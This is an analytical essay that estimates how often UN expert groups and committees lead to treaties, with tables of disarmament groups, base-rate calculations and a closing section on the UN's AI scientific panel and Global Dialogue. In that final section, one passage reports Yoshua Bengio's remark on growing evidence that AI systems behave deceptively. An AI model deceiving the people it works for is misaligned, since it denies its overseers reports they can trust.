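UNODA's list of expert groups on disarmament, with reports dated from 1958 to 2019, is a better sample because nobody chose the groups for their results. It includes forgotten studies of the naval arms race and military research as well as the cyber groups. UNODA doesn't say what came of each report, so the coding below relies on the wider historical record and some judgement.

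The list has 49 headings, including a duplicate for the group on napalm. Some headings cover several groups, so each final report counts as one group. The continuing group on autonomous weapons also counts once, which brings the total to 79 groups. This is slightly too many, because a few groups probably wrote two reports. Merging related headings, such as the two on ammunition, gives 34 subjects.

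A group counts as "followed by" a treaty or text if states adopted one on the question it had studied within ten years of its report. This test is looser than the outcome scale because it doesn't require documents linking the treaty or text to the report.

| Subject | Groups on the list | Groups that count, by report year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1 | 1958 | Treaty: partial test ban (1963) |
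| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 | 1968 | Treaty: Biological Weapons Convention (1971) |
| Incendiary weapons | 1 | 1972 | Treaty: protocol to the weapons convention (1980) |
| Nuclear weapons in Africa | 2 | 1992 | Treaty: African nuclear-weapon-free zone (1995) |
| Arms trade | 1 | 2008 | Treaty: Arms Trade Treaty (2013) |
| Military spending | 8 | 1976, 1977, 1980 | Text: standard form for voluntary reports (1980) |
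| Disarmament and development | 3 | 1981, 1986 | Text: action programme (1987) |
| Confidence-building | 1 | 1981 | Text: guidelines (1988) |
| Openness about arms transfers | 9 | 1991, 1992, 2003, 2006 | Text: voluntary arms register (1991) and revisions |
| Small arms | 5 | 1997, 1999, 2001, 2003 | Text: programme of action (2001), tracing instrument (2005) |
| Ammunition | 2 | 2008 | Text: technical guidelines (2011) |
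| Cyber security | 5 | 2010, 2013, 2015 | Text: eleven norms (2015) |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | The continuing group | Text: eleven principles (2019) |
| 21 other subjects | 35 | None | Neither |

Eight of the 21 other subjects concern nuclear weapons or technology: their effects, unilateral disarmament, fissile material, nuclear-free zones in general, nuclear technology for developing countries, Israel's nuclear weapons, Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, and verification, which also covers other weapons. Six concern other military matters: missiles, outer space, surprise attack, naval forces, conventional disarmament and military research. The last seven are regional disarmament, security concepts, disarmament institutions, disarmament education, a publicity campaign, the economic effects of the arms race, and the use of military resources to protect the environment.

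| | Treaty | Non-binding text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups (79) | 5 (6%) | 19 (24%) | 55 (70%) |
| Subjects (34) | 5 (15%) | 8 (24%) | 21 (62%) |

Counting groups helps estimate whether the next expert group will lead to a treaty, while counting subjects helps estimate whether a problem the UN studies, perhaps several times, will eventually get one. The difference is large because states often send the same subject back to new experts. For example, experts have repeatedly reviewed the arms register and usually made small changes or none. In 2009 they could not agree to add small arms as a category, according to NTI.

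A report classed as "neither" may still have been useful. Some of these groups only had to describe a problem, and a few may have influenced national policy.

### Doubtful calls in the coding

Three more subjects could count as treaty successes. A report on the effects of nuclear weapons came out in October 1967, eight months before the General Assembly approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but negotiations on the treaty were already far advanced. A 1985 report on nuclear-free zones came out less than two months before a treaty for the South Pacific, which the countries there had negotiated themselves. On small arms, the Assembly adopted a binding protocol against firearms trafficking in May 2001, but it came from separate talks on organised crime. The small arms conference that July had a wider subject. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) recall in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament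 negotiations* that states first envisaged a legally binding instrument there too, but settled for a political one.

Including all three would raise the total to eight of 34 subjects.

The experts also contributed more to some of the five treaties already counted than to others. Eastern and Western governments convened the 1958 conference on nuclear tests themselves, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the hardest kind to detect. The arms trade experts' report settled very little. Only the African group went on to draft its treaty. If a group must do that to be rated "binding rules" on the outcome scale, the count falls to one of 34.

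This count narrowly excludes some texts. The UN Disarmament Commission agreed on guidelines for regional disarmament in 1993 and for nuclear-free zones in 1999, both more than ten years after the expert reports. A code of conduct on ballistic missiles appeared in November 2002, four months after the first missile panel reported, but a group of missile-exporting countries had started it separately.

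### Groups that failed to agree

At least four of the listed groups ended without an agreed report. Two were the cyber groups of 2004–2005 and 2016–2017. The others dealt with missiles and with an arms race in outer space.

The Assembly set up three panels on missiles. The first had 22 experts and finished in 2002. Spies (2007), who monitored the Assembly's disarmament committee for a lawyers' group, described the panel's report as comprehensive and factual but without recommendations or conclusions that anyone could act on. The second met for three weeks in 2004 and, according to UNODA, reached no consensus on a report "given the complexity of the issue at hand". The third reported in 2008, but no treaty or agreed text followed. Two of the three panels agreed on reports, but none brought states closer to rules, so those agreements matter little for forecasting.

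In 2018 and 2019, the space group worked on elements of a binding agreement to prevent an arms race in space. It considered several drafts but reached no consensus, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on further practical measures*. Its successor, which received a two-paragraph mandate in 2022, adopted a report by consensus in 2024, as a study guide by the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025) shows. Neither group's work has led to a treaty.

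Expert groups normally need consensus, and Ebo and Prizeman note that a single objection has sometimes prevented a report. A resolution reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) sets a different rule for a group on nuclear disarmament verification, which will meet from January 2027 to September 2029. If members can't agree, each may add a personal view. This should make a report almost certain, but separate opinions would be weaker evidence of what governments can accept.

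A list of reports is a poor record of failure. It includes a failed group only if somebody submitted a note about the failure, and it shows that note in the same way as a full report. It omits proposals for groups that states never created.

UNODA's list also omits groups that succeeded. NTI describes two of them, a 2007 group that agreed on the first description of illicit arms brokering and a 2016 group on the arms register. The list has little after 2019 and omits three groups from around that time that appear on a separate UNODA page: the sixth cyber group, one on ammunition and one on the arms register. By June 2025, according to UNODA's calendar, states were holding a preparatory meeting for a Global Framework on ammunition, so work on at least one subject has advanced since the list ends. The experts on nuclear-free zones held their third session in July 2026.

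### Estimating a rate from a few cases

Four of six cyber groups (67%) agreed on a report, and none (0%) produced a treaty. The 0% can't be right as a forecast, because six groups failing to produce a treaty doesn't prove that a seventh would fail too.

A standard correction is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Laplace published in the 18th century. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it puts the chance of success in the next case at:

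(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The estimated chance that the next cyber group will agree on a report is then (4 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 62.5%. The estimated chance of a treaty is (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5%.

The rule follows from assuming that, before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each rate *p* is then weighted by how likely it makes the observed record of s successes in n cases, which is proportional to *p*^s × (1 − *p*)^(n − s). The weighted average of the rates is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

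The same weights also give a range, which is often more useful than the estimate. A 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the total weight. For the cyber groups' reports, it runs from 34% to 87%, so six cases rule out very low rates but not much else.

Readers can check the upper limit for treaties by hand. If none of *n* cases produced a treaty, the chance that the true rate is above *p* is (1 − *p*)^(n + 1). With six cases, (1 − *p*)^7 falls to 5% when *p* is about 35%, which is the upper end of the 1% to 35% range for a treaty.

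The rule works only if the past cases resemble the next one and do not depend on each other. The cyber groups meet these conditions poorly, since they shared a subject and many members, and each built on the previous group's report. The 12.5% estimate for a treaty comes entirely from the imaginary success the rule adds, and it is too high because none of the groups could negotiate a treaty. Another common method adds half a success and half a failure instead, which lowers the estimate to 7%.

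This choice matters much less in a large sample. For the 79 listed groups, the two methods give 7.4% and 6.9%.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The next table applies the rule of succession to several reference classes. The last column gives the chance of a treaty or a non-binding text. The first two rows use the outcome scale, and the others use the looser test for the UNODA list.

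| Reference class | Treaties | Chance of a treaty | 90% range | Chance of a treaty or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber expert groups | 0 of 6 | 12.5% | 1–35% | 50% |
| Bodies scored above, at ten years | 2 of 16 | 17% | 5–33% | 44% |
| Listed subjects | 5 of 34 | 17% | 8–28% | 39% |
| Listed groups, all years | 5 of 79 | 7% | 3–13% | 31% |
| Listed groups, reports before 1980 | 3 of 12 | 29% | 11–49% | 43% |
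| Listed groups, reports from the 1980s | 0 of 27 | 3% | 0–10% | 17% |
| Listed groups, reports from 1990 to 2019 | 2 of 40 | 7% | 2–15% | 38% |

The expected rate of treaties depends most on the period used to estimate it. The rate is more than a quarter based only on groups before 1980, but almost zero based only on those from the 1980s. In that decade the Assembly commissioned many general studies, on subjects such as concepts of security, and few of them proposed anything that states could sign.

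The most recent period is probably the best guide to a new expert group, because the groups have changed. Ebo and Prizeman write that these groups formally only advise the Secretary-General but increasingly serve as forums where governments negotiate. That may help explain why texts are more common after 1990 than in the 1980s. A few of the latest groups could still succeed, so the figures for 1990 to 2019 could rise slightly.

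The estimate also depends on how doubtful cases are coded. Counting one success among the 34 subjects instead of five lowers it from 17% to 6%, and counting eight raises it to 25%. The ranges in the table were calculated as if the coding were correct, so they do not include this uncertainty.

The cyber groups are again a misleading sample for the narrower question of whether a group will agree on any report. The list has 27 groups that reported from 2000 to 2019, and at most 23 of them reached agreement. Using 23, the rule of succession gives an 83% chance of agreement, with a range of 70% to 93%, compared with 62.5% for the cyber groups alone. The true figure may be lower because the list undercounts failures.

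### How long a treaty takes

Five of the listed subjects have a treaty. The gap between the report and the treaty was three years for biological weapons and for Africa, five for nuclear tests and for the arms trade, and eight for incendiary weapons. The median gap was five years.

The median is safer than the average here. The 1958 experts studied how to detect violations of a suspension of nuclear tests, so one could argue that the real result was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests. Counting that treaty instead would lengthen the gap from five years to 38 and raise the average from about five years to 11, but the median would stay at five.

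Four of the 20 bodies and processes in the first table have produced treaties. From creation to treaty, the cybercrime committee took 5.0 years, the arms trade process 6.3, the outer space committee 7.0 and the high seas process 18.6. The median is 6.7 years.

States spent much of that time deciding whether to negotiate. Once they had decided to, the climate convention took 1.4 years, the convention against corruption 2.9, the arms trade treaty 3.3, the cybercrime convention 5.0 and the high seas treaty 8.0. The median was 3.3 years.

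These medians cover only the processes that produced a treaty, and the typical result across all 20 bodies is no treaty. The autonomous weapons group has worked for ten years without one, and the forest bodies for 31.

The rule of succession can also use years as its cases, which helps with standing committees. The outer space committee has drafted no treaty in the 47 years since 1979, so the chance of one next year is 1 / 49, or 2%. After *n* years without a treaty, the chance of none in the next *m* years is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of ten more years without a treaty is therefore 48 / 58, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. This is too high for the space committee as things stand, because the formula uses only the number of years without a treaty, and the United States opposes new binding agreements there.

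### How many organisations survive

Researchers have also counted whole populations of international organisations. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied economic organisations since 1950 and sorted them into three groups:

- 52% were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress on their mandates;
- about 38% were "zombies", which kept operating but fell well short of their goals;
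- about 10% were dead, with no meetings or visible activity.

The most important finding for forecasting is that zombie organisations outnumber dead ones by almost four to one. A count of surviving organisations would have treated the zombies as successes. Gray links an organisation's health to its staff, particularly to whether it can attract good people and let them act independently. An office in an unattractive location can therefore handicap an organisation for a long time.

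A body that fails at its original task may still achieve something later. The West African economic community ECOWAS did little to free trade in its first 15 years, then turned to peacekeeping and became known for it. Gray (2026) argues in a policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because regular meetings preserve legal authority and working relationships until politics changes. The high seas group fits this argument, since it met for years before it recommended a treaty, but almost any idle body can claim to be waiting for better conditions.

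Estimates of how many international organisations die vary a good deal. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, cite an earlier count by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni in which 39% of the organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. They checked and recoded the available data and found 140 deaths among 534 organisations, or 26%. The rate was 10% for major organisations, defined as those with many members, strong institutions or a large staff, and 33% for minor ones.

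The disagreement is partly about when an organisation counts as dead. In the earlier count, almost half of the dead organisations had merged with or been absorbed by another, or had handed over to a successor. The League of Nations, for example, no longer exists, but the UN took over much of its work.

None of these rates applies directly to the bodies the UN creates. The two counts of deaths cover organisations that states founded by agreement, and leave out those that an existing organisation set up. Gray's sample consists of economic organisations with their own offices and staff, which UN expert groups lack. For permanent UN committees, the earlier figure of roughly one closure in five over ten years is a better base rate, though it doesn't show how many of the survivors are zombies.

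The outcome scale records a body's best result, so it is better for assessing whether a new body will ever produce results. Gray's categories reflect what a body does now, which makes them better for assessing whether an old one, such as the outer space committee, is still productive.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty ranks highest on the outcome scale, but many treaties may have little effect. Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, led a ten-year review of research on their effects. His team searched 11 databases and found, among 24,096 records, 224 studies that measured what treaties had done, as he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

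The team compared treaties in six policy areas. Those on trade and finance were associated with measurable progress towards their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, and security were not, and Hoffman says some may have caused harm. The team also tested four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

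Almost every treaty in the cases above falls in one of the five weaker areas. The Arms Trade Treaty is a security treaty, despite its name.

The result may understate what these treaties achieve. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the analysis covered 53. Researchers can also measure trade flows far more easily than wars that did not happen. When nearly every country joins a treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, few non-members remain for comparison, so researchers may miss a real effect. The lab says the evidence needs to improve.

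The review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal. Ratification had much smaller effects, and entry into force had none. If that is right, a treaty and a widely accepted non-binding text may differ less in practice than the outcome scale suggests.

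## What separates the bodies that produced rules from the rest

All four processes that ended in treaties had a mandate to negotiate one, and none of the other eight cases compared here did. Where the major powers disagreed, supporters of a treaty also needed a way to put it to a vote. A majority could then adopt the treaty over a major power's objection, though that power could still refuse to join.

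### Twelve cases on five features

The grid combines related bodies, such as the cyber groups, and splits the space committee's record at 1979, when it finished its last treaty. The "Major powers" column records whether the United States, China and Russia all accepted binding rules when negotiations began or could have begun. For the early space talks, it covers only the two superpowers.

| Case | Mandate to negotiate a treaty | Major powers all accepted binding rules | Decision rule | Members | Existing treaty to feed | Best result |
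|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space committee to 1979 | Yes | Yes | Consensus | 24–47 | Not at first | Binding rules |
| Space committee since 1980 | Yes | No | Consensus | Over 50, now 110 | Yes | Non-binding text |
| Arms trade | From 2009 | No | Consensus, then Assembly vote | All states | No | Binding rules |
| High seas | From 2015 | None objected | Two-thirds vote in reserve | All states | Yes | Binding rules |
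| Cybercrime committee | Yes | No | Two-thirds vote in reserve | All states | No | Binding rules |
| Cyber security groups | No | No | Consensus | 15–25, later all states | No | Non-binding text |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | Consensus | 128 | Yes | Non-binding text |
| Forests | No | No | Consensus in practice | All states | No | Non-binding text |
| Migration | No | Not at issue | Consensus, then Assembly vote | All states | No | Non-binding text |
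| Internet forum | No | No | Takes no decisions | Open to anyone | No | Influential report |
| IPCC | No | Not at issue | Consensus | 195 | From 1992 | Influential report |
| IPBES | No | Not at issue | Consensus | About 150 | Yes | Influential report |
| Agriculture assessment | No | Not at issue | Consensus, with reservations | 58 at approval | No | Nothing |

A body that may only discuss a subject can't adopt a treaty on it, so the link between mandates and treaties is partly a matter of definition. A mandate to draft treaties also doesn't guarantee that a body will produce them. The space committee kept that mandate after 1979 but has not drafted a treaty since.

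The effect of the decision rule depends on what the major powers want. No major power opposed starting talks on the first space treaties or, by 2015, on the high seas. At least one withheld its support on the arms trade and on cybercrime, but in both cases the Assembly or the negotiators could vote. The Moon Agreement is a partial exception because the major powers let it pass by consensus and then did not join it.

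The number of members doesn't explain which bodies produced binding rules. The space committee was small when it drafted its treaties, while the talks that produced the high seas and cybercrime treaties were open to every state.

An existing treaty matters more for reports, and the agriculture assessment suffered from the lack of one. But the IPCC's first report came out before the climate convention existed, so a panel needs a body with a decision to make more than it needs a treaty. Ongoing negotiations can serve the same purpose. UNIDIR's *Disarmament Machinery* (2010) notes that a group of scientific experts laid the technical groundwork for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. The internet forum is an exception to the pattern, though its grade is based on a single manual.

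### How consensus works as a veto

The consensus rule can hide how many states oppose a text. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so if that delegation is won over, another may simply object in its place.

Objectors also have reasons to use the veto before talks start. Caughley (2011), in *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament*, asks why a state would block a mandate when it could still block the final text. One answer is that rejecting a finished text after years of work brings much more pressure. A treaty can also create expectations for states that never join it, and supporters may take a blocked text to another forum.

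This last fear is reasonable. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Precedents like this help explain why Russia fought over the word "negotiate" in 2026, even though any protocol on autonomous weapons would still have needed its consent.

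States don't always use a right to vote, however. Review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay. According to Ebo and Prizeman, they had never done so by early 2026, even though the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree. Most parties thought an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. Parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons can vote too, but took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

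States can also disagree without using their veto. In 2023 Russia and Belarus dissociated themselves from a set of voluntary guidelines on managing ammunition. The working group then recorded that it had adopted its report "without a vote" instead of "by consensus". This option works best for non-binding texts, because an objector loses little by letting others go ahead.

### Evidence that design is a symptom

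One explanation of the grid is that two design features, a negotiating mandate and a right to vote, make treaties more likely. The rival explanation is that states grant strong mandates only where they already agree, in which case their agreement would explain both the mandate and the treaty.

The Conference on Disarmament is the best evidence for the second view. The conference and its predecessors always worked by consensus. They negotiated treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but the conference has produced none since 1996. The consensus rule stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the treaties stopped.

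*Mandate and Working Methods in the Conference on Disarmament* (Cartagena, 2019) attributes the early treaties largely to deals the two superpowers had made beforehand. In August 1975, for example, they presented identical drafts of a treaty against altering the environment as a weapon. Other members changed some details, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty the following year. After the Cold War, members stopped following two blocs and began putting their own security interests first.

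Some states want a treaty on material for nuclear weapons first, while others insist on parallel talks about weapons in space. UNIDIR's paper quotes a description of political will "pulling with equal force in opposite directions", which is more useful than the common explanation among diplomats that political will is lacking.

But the conference's procedures also changed. Cartagena, a Spanish diplomat, recounts that its yearly work programme was once a simple timetable, which members sometimes did without. They finished the test ban in 1996 without formally adopting one. From the mid-1990s they came to expect the programme to include negotiating mandates, and later they bundled several mandates together. The consensus rule stayed the same, but an objection to one mandate could now block the whole programme. Membership also grew, from ten in the first predecessor body to 65. The conference's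 record therefore shows that consensus can work when the leading powers agree, but it doesn't show that procedure is irrelevant.

Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether treaties change what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little. Von Stein (2005) likewise warned in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that states may sign treaties that require little change from them. Similarly, UN bodies with strong mandates may do well because states give those mandates to the easiest subjects. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied to von Stein that a treaty can both attract willing states and influence them afterwards, which could also be true of a mandate.

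Research on international organisations links their rules to their membership. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that the number of members affects whether states give up their veto. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies is related to an organisation's design, though only in general-purpose organisations. It is therefore risky to treat decision rules as if they were assigned at random.

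But rules don't simply follow from agreement on a particular subject either. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Gould (2016) examined 219 organisations and found an abrupt, widespread rise in consensus decision-making. Such a broad shift is hard to explain by states' views on each organisation's subject.

### Evidence that design matters

The strongest statistical evidence that design matters comes from *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021), which covers 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. It compared the number of decisions each organisation's main body made per year with that body's past average. In the long run, output grew more in organisations that made more use of majority voting. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of the study's voting scale was associated with a rise of 0.14 on an index where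 1 means no change.

The number of members had no significant effect in the main models, which fits the grid. The presence of one dominant power and differences in how members voted at the UN had no significant effect either. The voting result seems to be only weak evidence against prior agreement as an explanation, because a country's general voting record is a poor indicator of whether it wants a treaty on a specific subject such as arms exports.

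The study has other limits. It counted all decisions equally, whether minor or major. The effect of voting was also no longer significant when the researchers left out their controls for events in particular years. Formal rules may matter less than an organisation's independence in practice. Lall finds in *Beyond Institutional Design* that the main obstacle to good performance is states using organisations to pursue narrow national interests.

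The UN cases provide more direct evidence that the decision rule matters. The Assembly adopted the arms trade treaty by vote five days after the conference had failed to adopt it. The text and the objectors were the same and only the rule had changed, which makes this the closest of these cases to a controlled experiment. But the Assembly had given the conference its mandate only after the United States changed its position, so prior agreement mattered too.

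States sometimes grant strong mandates even where they disagree. A majority in the Assembly opened treaty talks on cybercrime against the wishes of major powers. The Assembly also called a conference to negotiate the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. None of the five recognised nuclear powers took part.

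Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons and points to the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. However, the United States, China and Russia have joined none of the three.

A body's design therefore does more than prior agreement to explain whether states adopt a treaty, though prior agreement better explains which states it binds. The major space powers wanted the first four space treaties and joined them, but the United States and Russia remain outside both the arms trade and high seas treaties. Supporters of a treaty without them shouldn't expect the same result as from one that the major powers helped to write.

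### What twelve cases can show

If mandates had nothing to do with treaties, the chance that the four cases with treaties would be exactly the four with mandates would be 1 in 495, because there are 495 ways to choose four cases from twelve. The figure isn't decisive, because the link between mandates and treaties is partly true by definition and the cases influenced each other.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because it favours well-documented bodies and the grid leaves out some that had a mandate to negotiate and failed. The talks on cluster munitions ended without a protocol in 2011. In 1998 the Conference on Disarmament set up a group to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, but the group stopped work after three weeks and never resumed. Adding these two would cut the success rate of negotiating mandates from four out of four to four out of six.

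The grid also can't show how much each feature contributes, because it has only 13 rows and there would be 32 combinations even if every feature had only two values. Some entries involve judgement, particularly those on what the major powers accepted, and signs of early agreement are easy to find once a treaty exists.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The space treaties show that a body that decides by consensus can produce binding rules, and the high seas treaty shows that a body with a large membership can too. The cybercrime convention shows that talks can end in a treaty even if the United States did not support their mandate. Finding many more failures would not change these conclusions, but it would change any estimate of how much a mandate raises the odds of producing rules.

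### Signs in the first two years

A forecaster can check five things within two years of a body's creation.

| Sign | Where to look | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The verb in the mandate | Founding resolution | "Negotiate" makes a treaty possible; "study" or "discuss" means that states must first take another decision |
| A way to vote | Founding resolution and rules of procedure | A few objectors may be unable to block the text |
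| The major powers' positions | Votes and statements on the founding resolution | Opposition makes it less likely that they will join a treaty |
| Compatible drafts from rival powers | First sessions | Binding rules that the rivals would accept are within reach |
| A user with a decision to make | Founding resolution and treaty calendars | A report is more likely to have influence |

The first and last signs are the most useful because anyone can check them against a published text. The IPCC showed the last sign in its first year, because the Assembly was already considering a climate convention. Early quarrels over procedure are a less reliable sign, since the arms trade conference opened with one and the treaty still followed within a year.

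These signs are more useful for spotting quick successes than for ruling out slow ones. Of the four processes that produced treaties, only the cybercrime committee would have looked promising after two years. By then the space committee still faced a Soviet boycott, the arms trade experts had settled little, and the high seas group had met only once.

A weak start is therefore good evidence against a treaty within five years but much weaker evidence against one within 20. The arms trade and high seas processes had good prospects of producing treaties only once the General Assembly gave them a mandate to negotiate. A new negotiating mandate should change a forecast more than several years of ordinary meetings would.

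## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva five days later. Neither body can write rules, but in 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.

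### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. It recommended an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a global fund for AI and an AI office in the Secretariat.

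Days later, on 22 September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In it they agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* by CADE, an alliance of civil society groups. The advisory body probably deserves some credit, but less than the order of events suggests, because drafts of the compact had included both ideas since the spring. The body's interim report of December 2023 is more likely to have influenced those drafts.

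The compact left the details open. States negotiated them in New York for several months, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

### What the two bodies may do

The table summarises the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
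| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss international cooperation and share good practice |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Product | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short briefs on single themes | A yearly summary by two co-chairs |
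| Meetings with governments | Presents its report at the Dialogue and updates the Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |

Both bodies must stay out of military AI, so the talks on autonomous weapons can't turn to the panel for evidence.

Neither body has its own budget. The Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must publish. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has also long depended on voluntary contributions. This funding creates an extra risk for the panel, because AI companies could help pay for an assessment of their own products.

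The resolution sets no end date. It says only that the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue both mandates when it reviews the compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The current panel members' terms run until February 2029.

The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance before the review. This is the only part of the resolution where governments are supposed to agree on anything of substance. The Assembly didn't say whether one objector could block the result, or what would happen if the consultations failed.

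### The vote on the panel's members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations (2026). Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest.

Guterres proposed 40 experts on 4 February 2026, including two from the United States, two from Germany and one from Russia, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. The United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly then appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

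America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the US radio station WTOP. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China group of developing countries, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", the United Nations recorded.

The margin makes support look stronger than it was, because 72 of the 193 member states did not take part in the vote. Still, the United States was almost alone in voting against the panel, which it had let the Assembly create without a vote less than six months earlier.

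### The preliminary report

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The 40 members wrote the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It covers seven areas:

- AI science and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and farming;
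- the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- the management and governance of AI.

The panel's central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The panel also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive. The report isn't supposed to prescribe anything, but a government that accepts this argument would have to act on weaker evidence than it normally requires.

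The co-chairs went further in their own statements. Bengio pointed to growing evidence that AI systems behave deceptively. He said science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa said that on the present path, humanity would fail to realise AI's potential gains.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, stressed a different part of the report. He said AI benefits places that already have institutions, skills and data, but can displace workers and widen inequality elsewhere. Many governments at the Dialogue were more concerned with this problem than with catastrophic risks.

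The press release calls the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That slightly overstates its novelty, because the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired, came out in January 2025 with advisers from 30 countries. But that earlier report dealt mainly with the risks of general-purpose systems, so the UN panel's subject is wider.

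The panel has since begun to publish short briefs on single themes, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### Independence and distance from governments

Unlike the climate and biodiversity panels, the AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its findings. Governments could nominate candidates, and they can question the co-chairs in the Assembly, but the resolution gives them no role in choosing the report's scope or wording.

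The lack of line-by-line approval makes the panel fast and stops governments from weakening its text. A report on AI that took as long as the IPCC's would describe systems nobody used any more. Line-by-line approval would probably have made a finding that safeguards can't keep pace with AI much vaguer, and might have removed it.

Guterres also argued that an independent panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity. Few governments can assess advanced AI themselves.

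Governments have less reason to accept the panel's findings because they did not approve them. The United States has agreed to nothing in the panel's report and can easily ignore it. But approval might not have helped much. It did not secure lasting support for the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and an approval session would have given opponents of the AI panel a chance to delay its work.

The panel may also be too dependent on the UN. Guterres chose the list of members while campaigning for global AI governance, and the panel relies on his Secretariat for support. The open call, the disclosure rules and the Assembly's vote limit this problem. The co-chairs' public statements may do more damage. Ressa's statement that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits" was a political judgement, and a government that dislikes the report could quote it as evidence of bias.

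The design suits a subject that changes as quickly as AI, but it leaves the panel dependent on other bodies to turn its findings into policy. The Dialogue is the obvious candidate.

### The Geneva meeting

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a large AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Its co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the new UN forum on cyber security. Governments and other groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. The programme's four themes were AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

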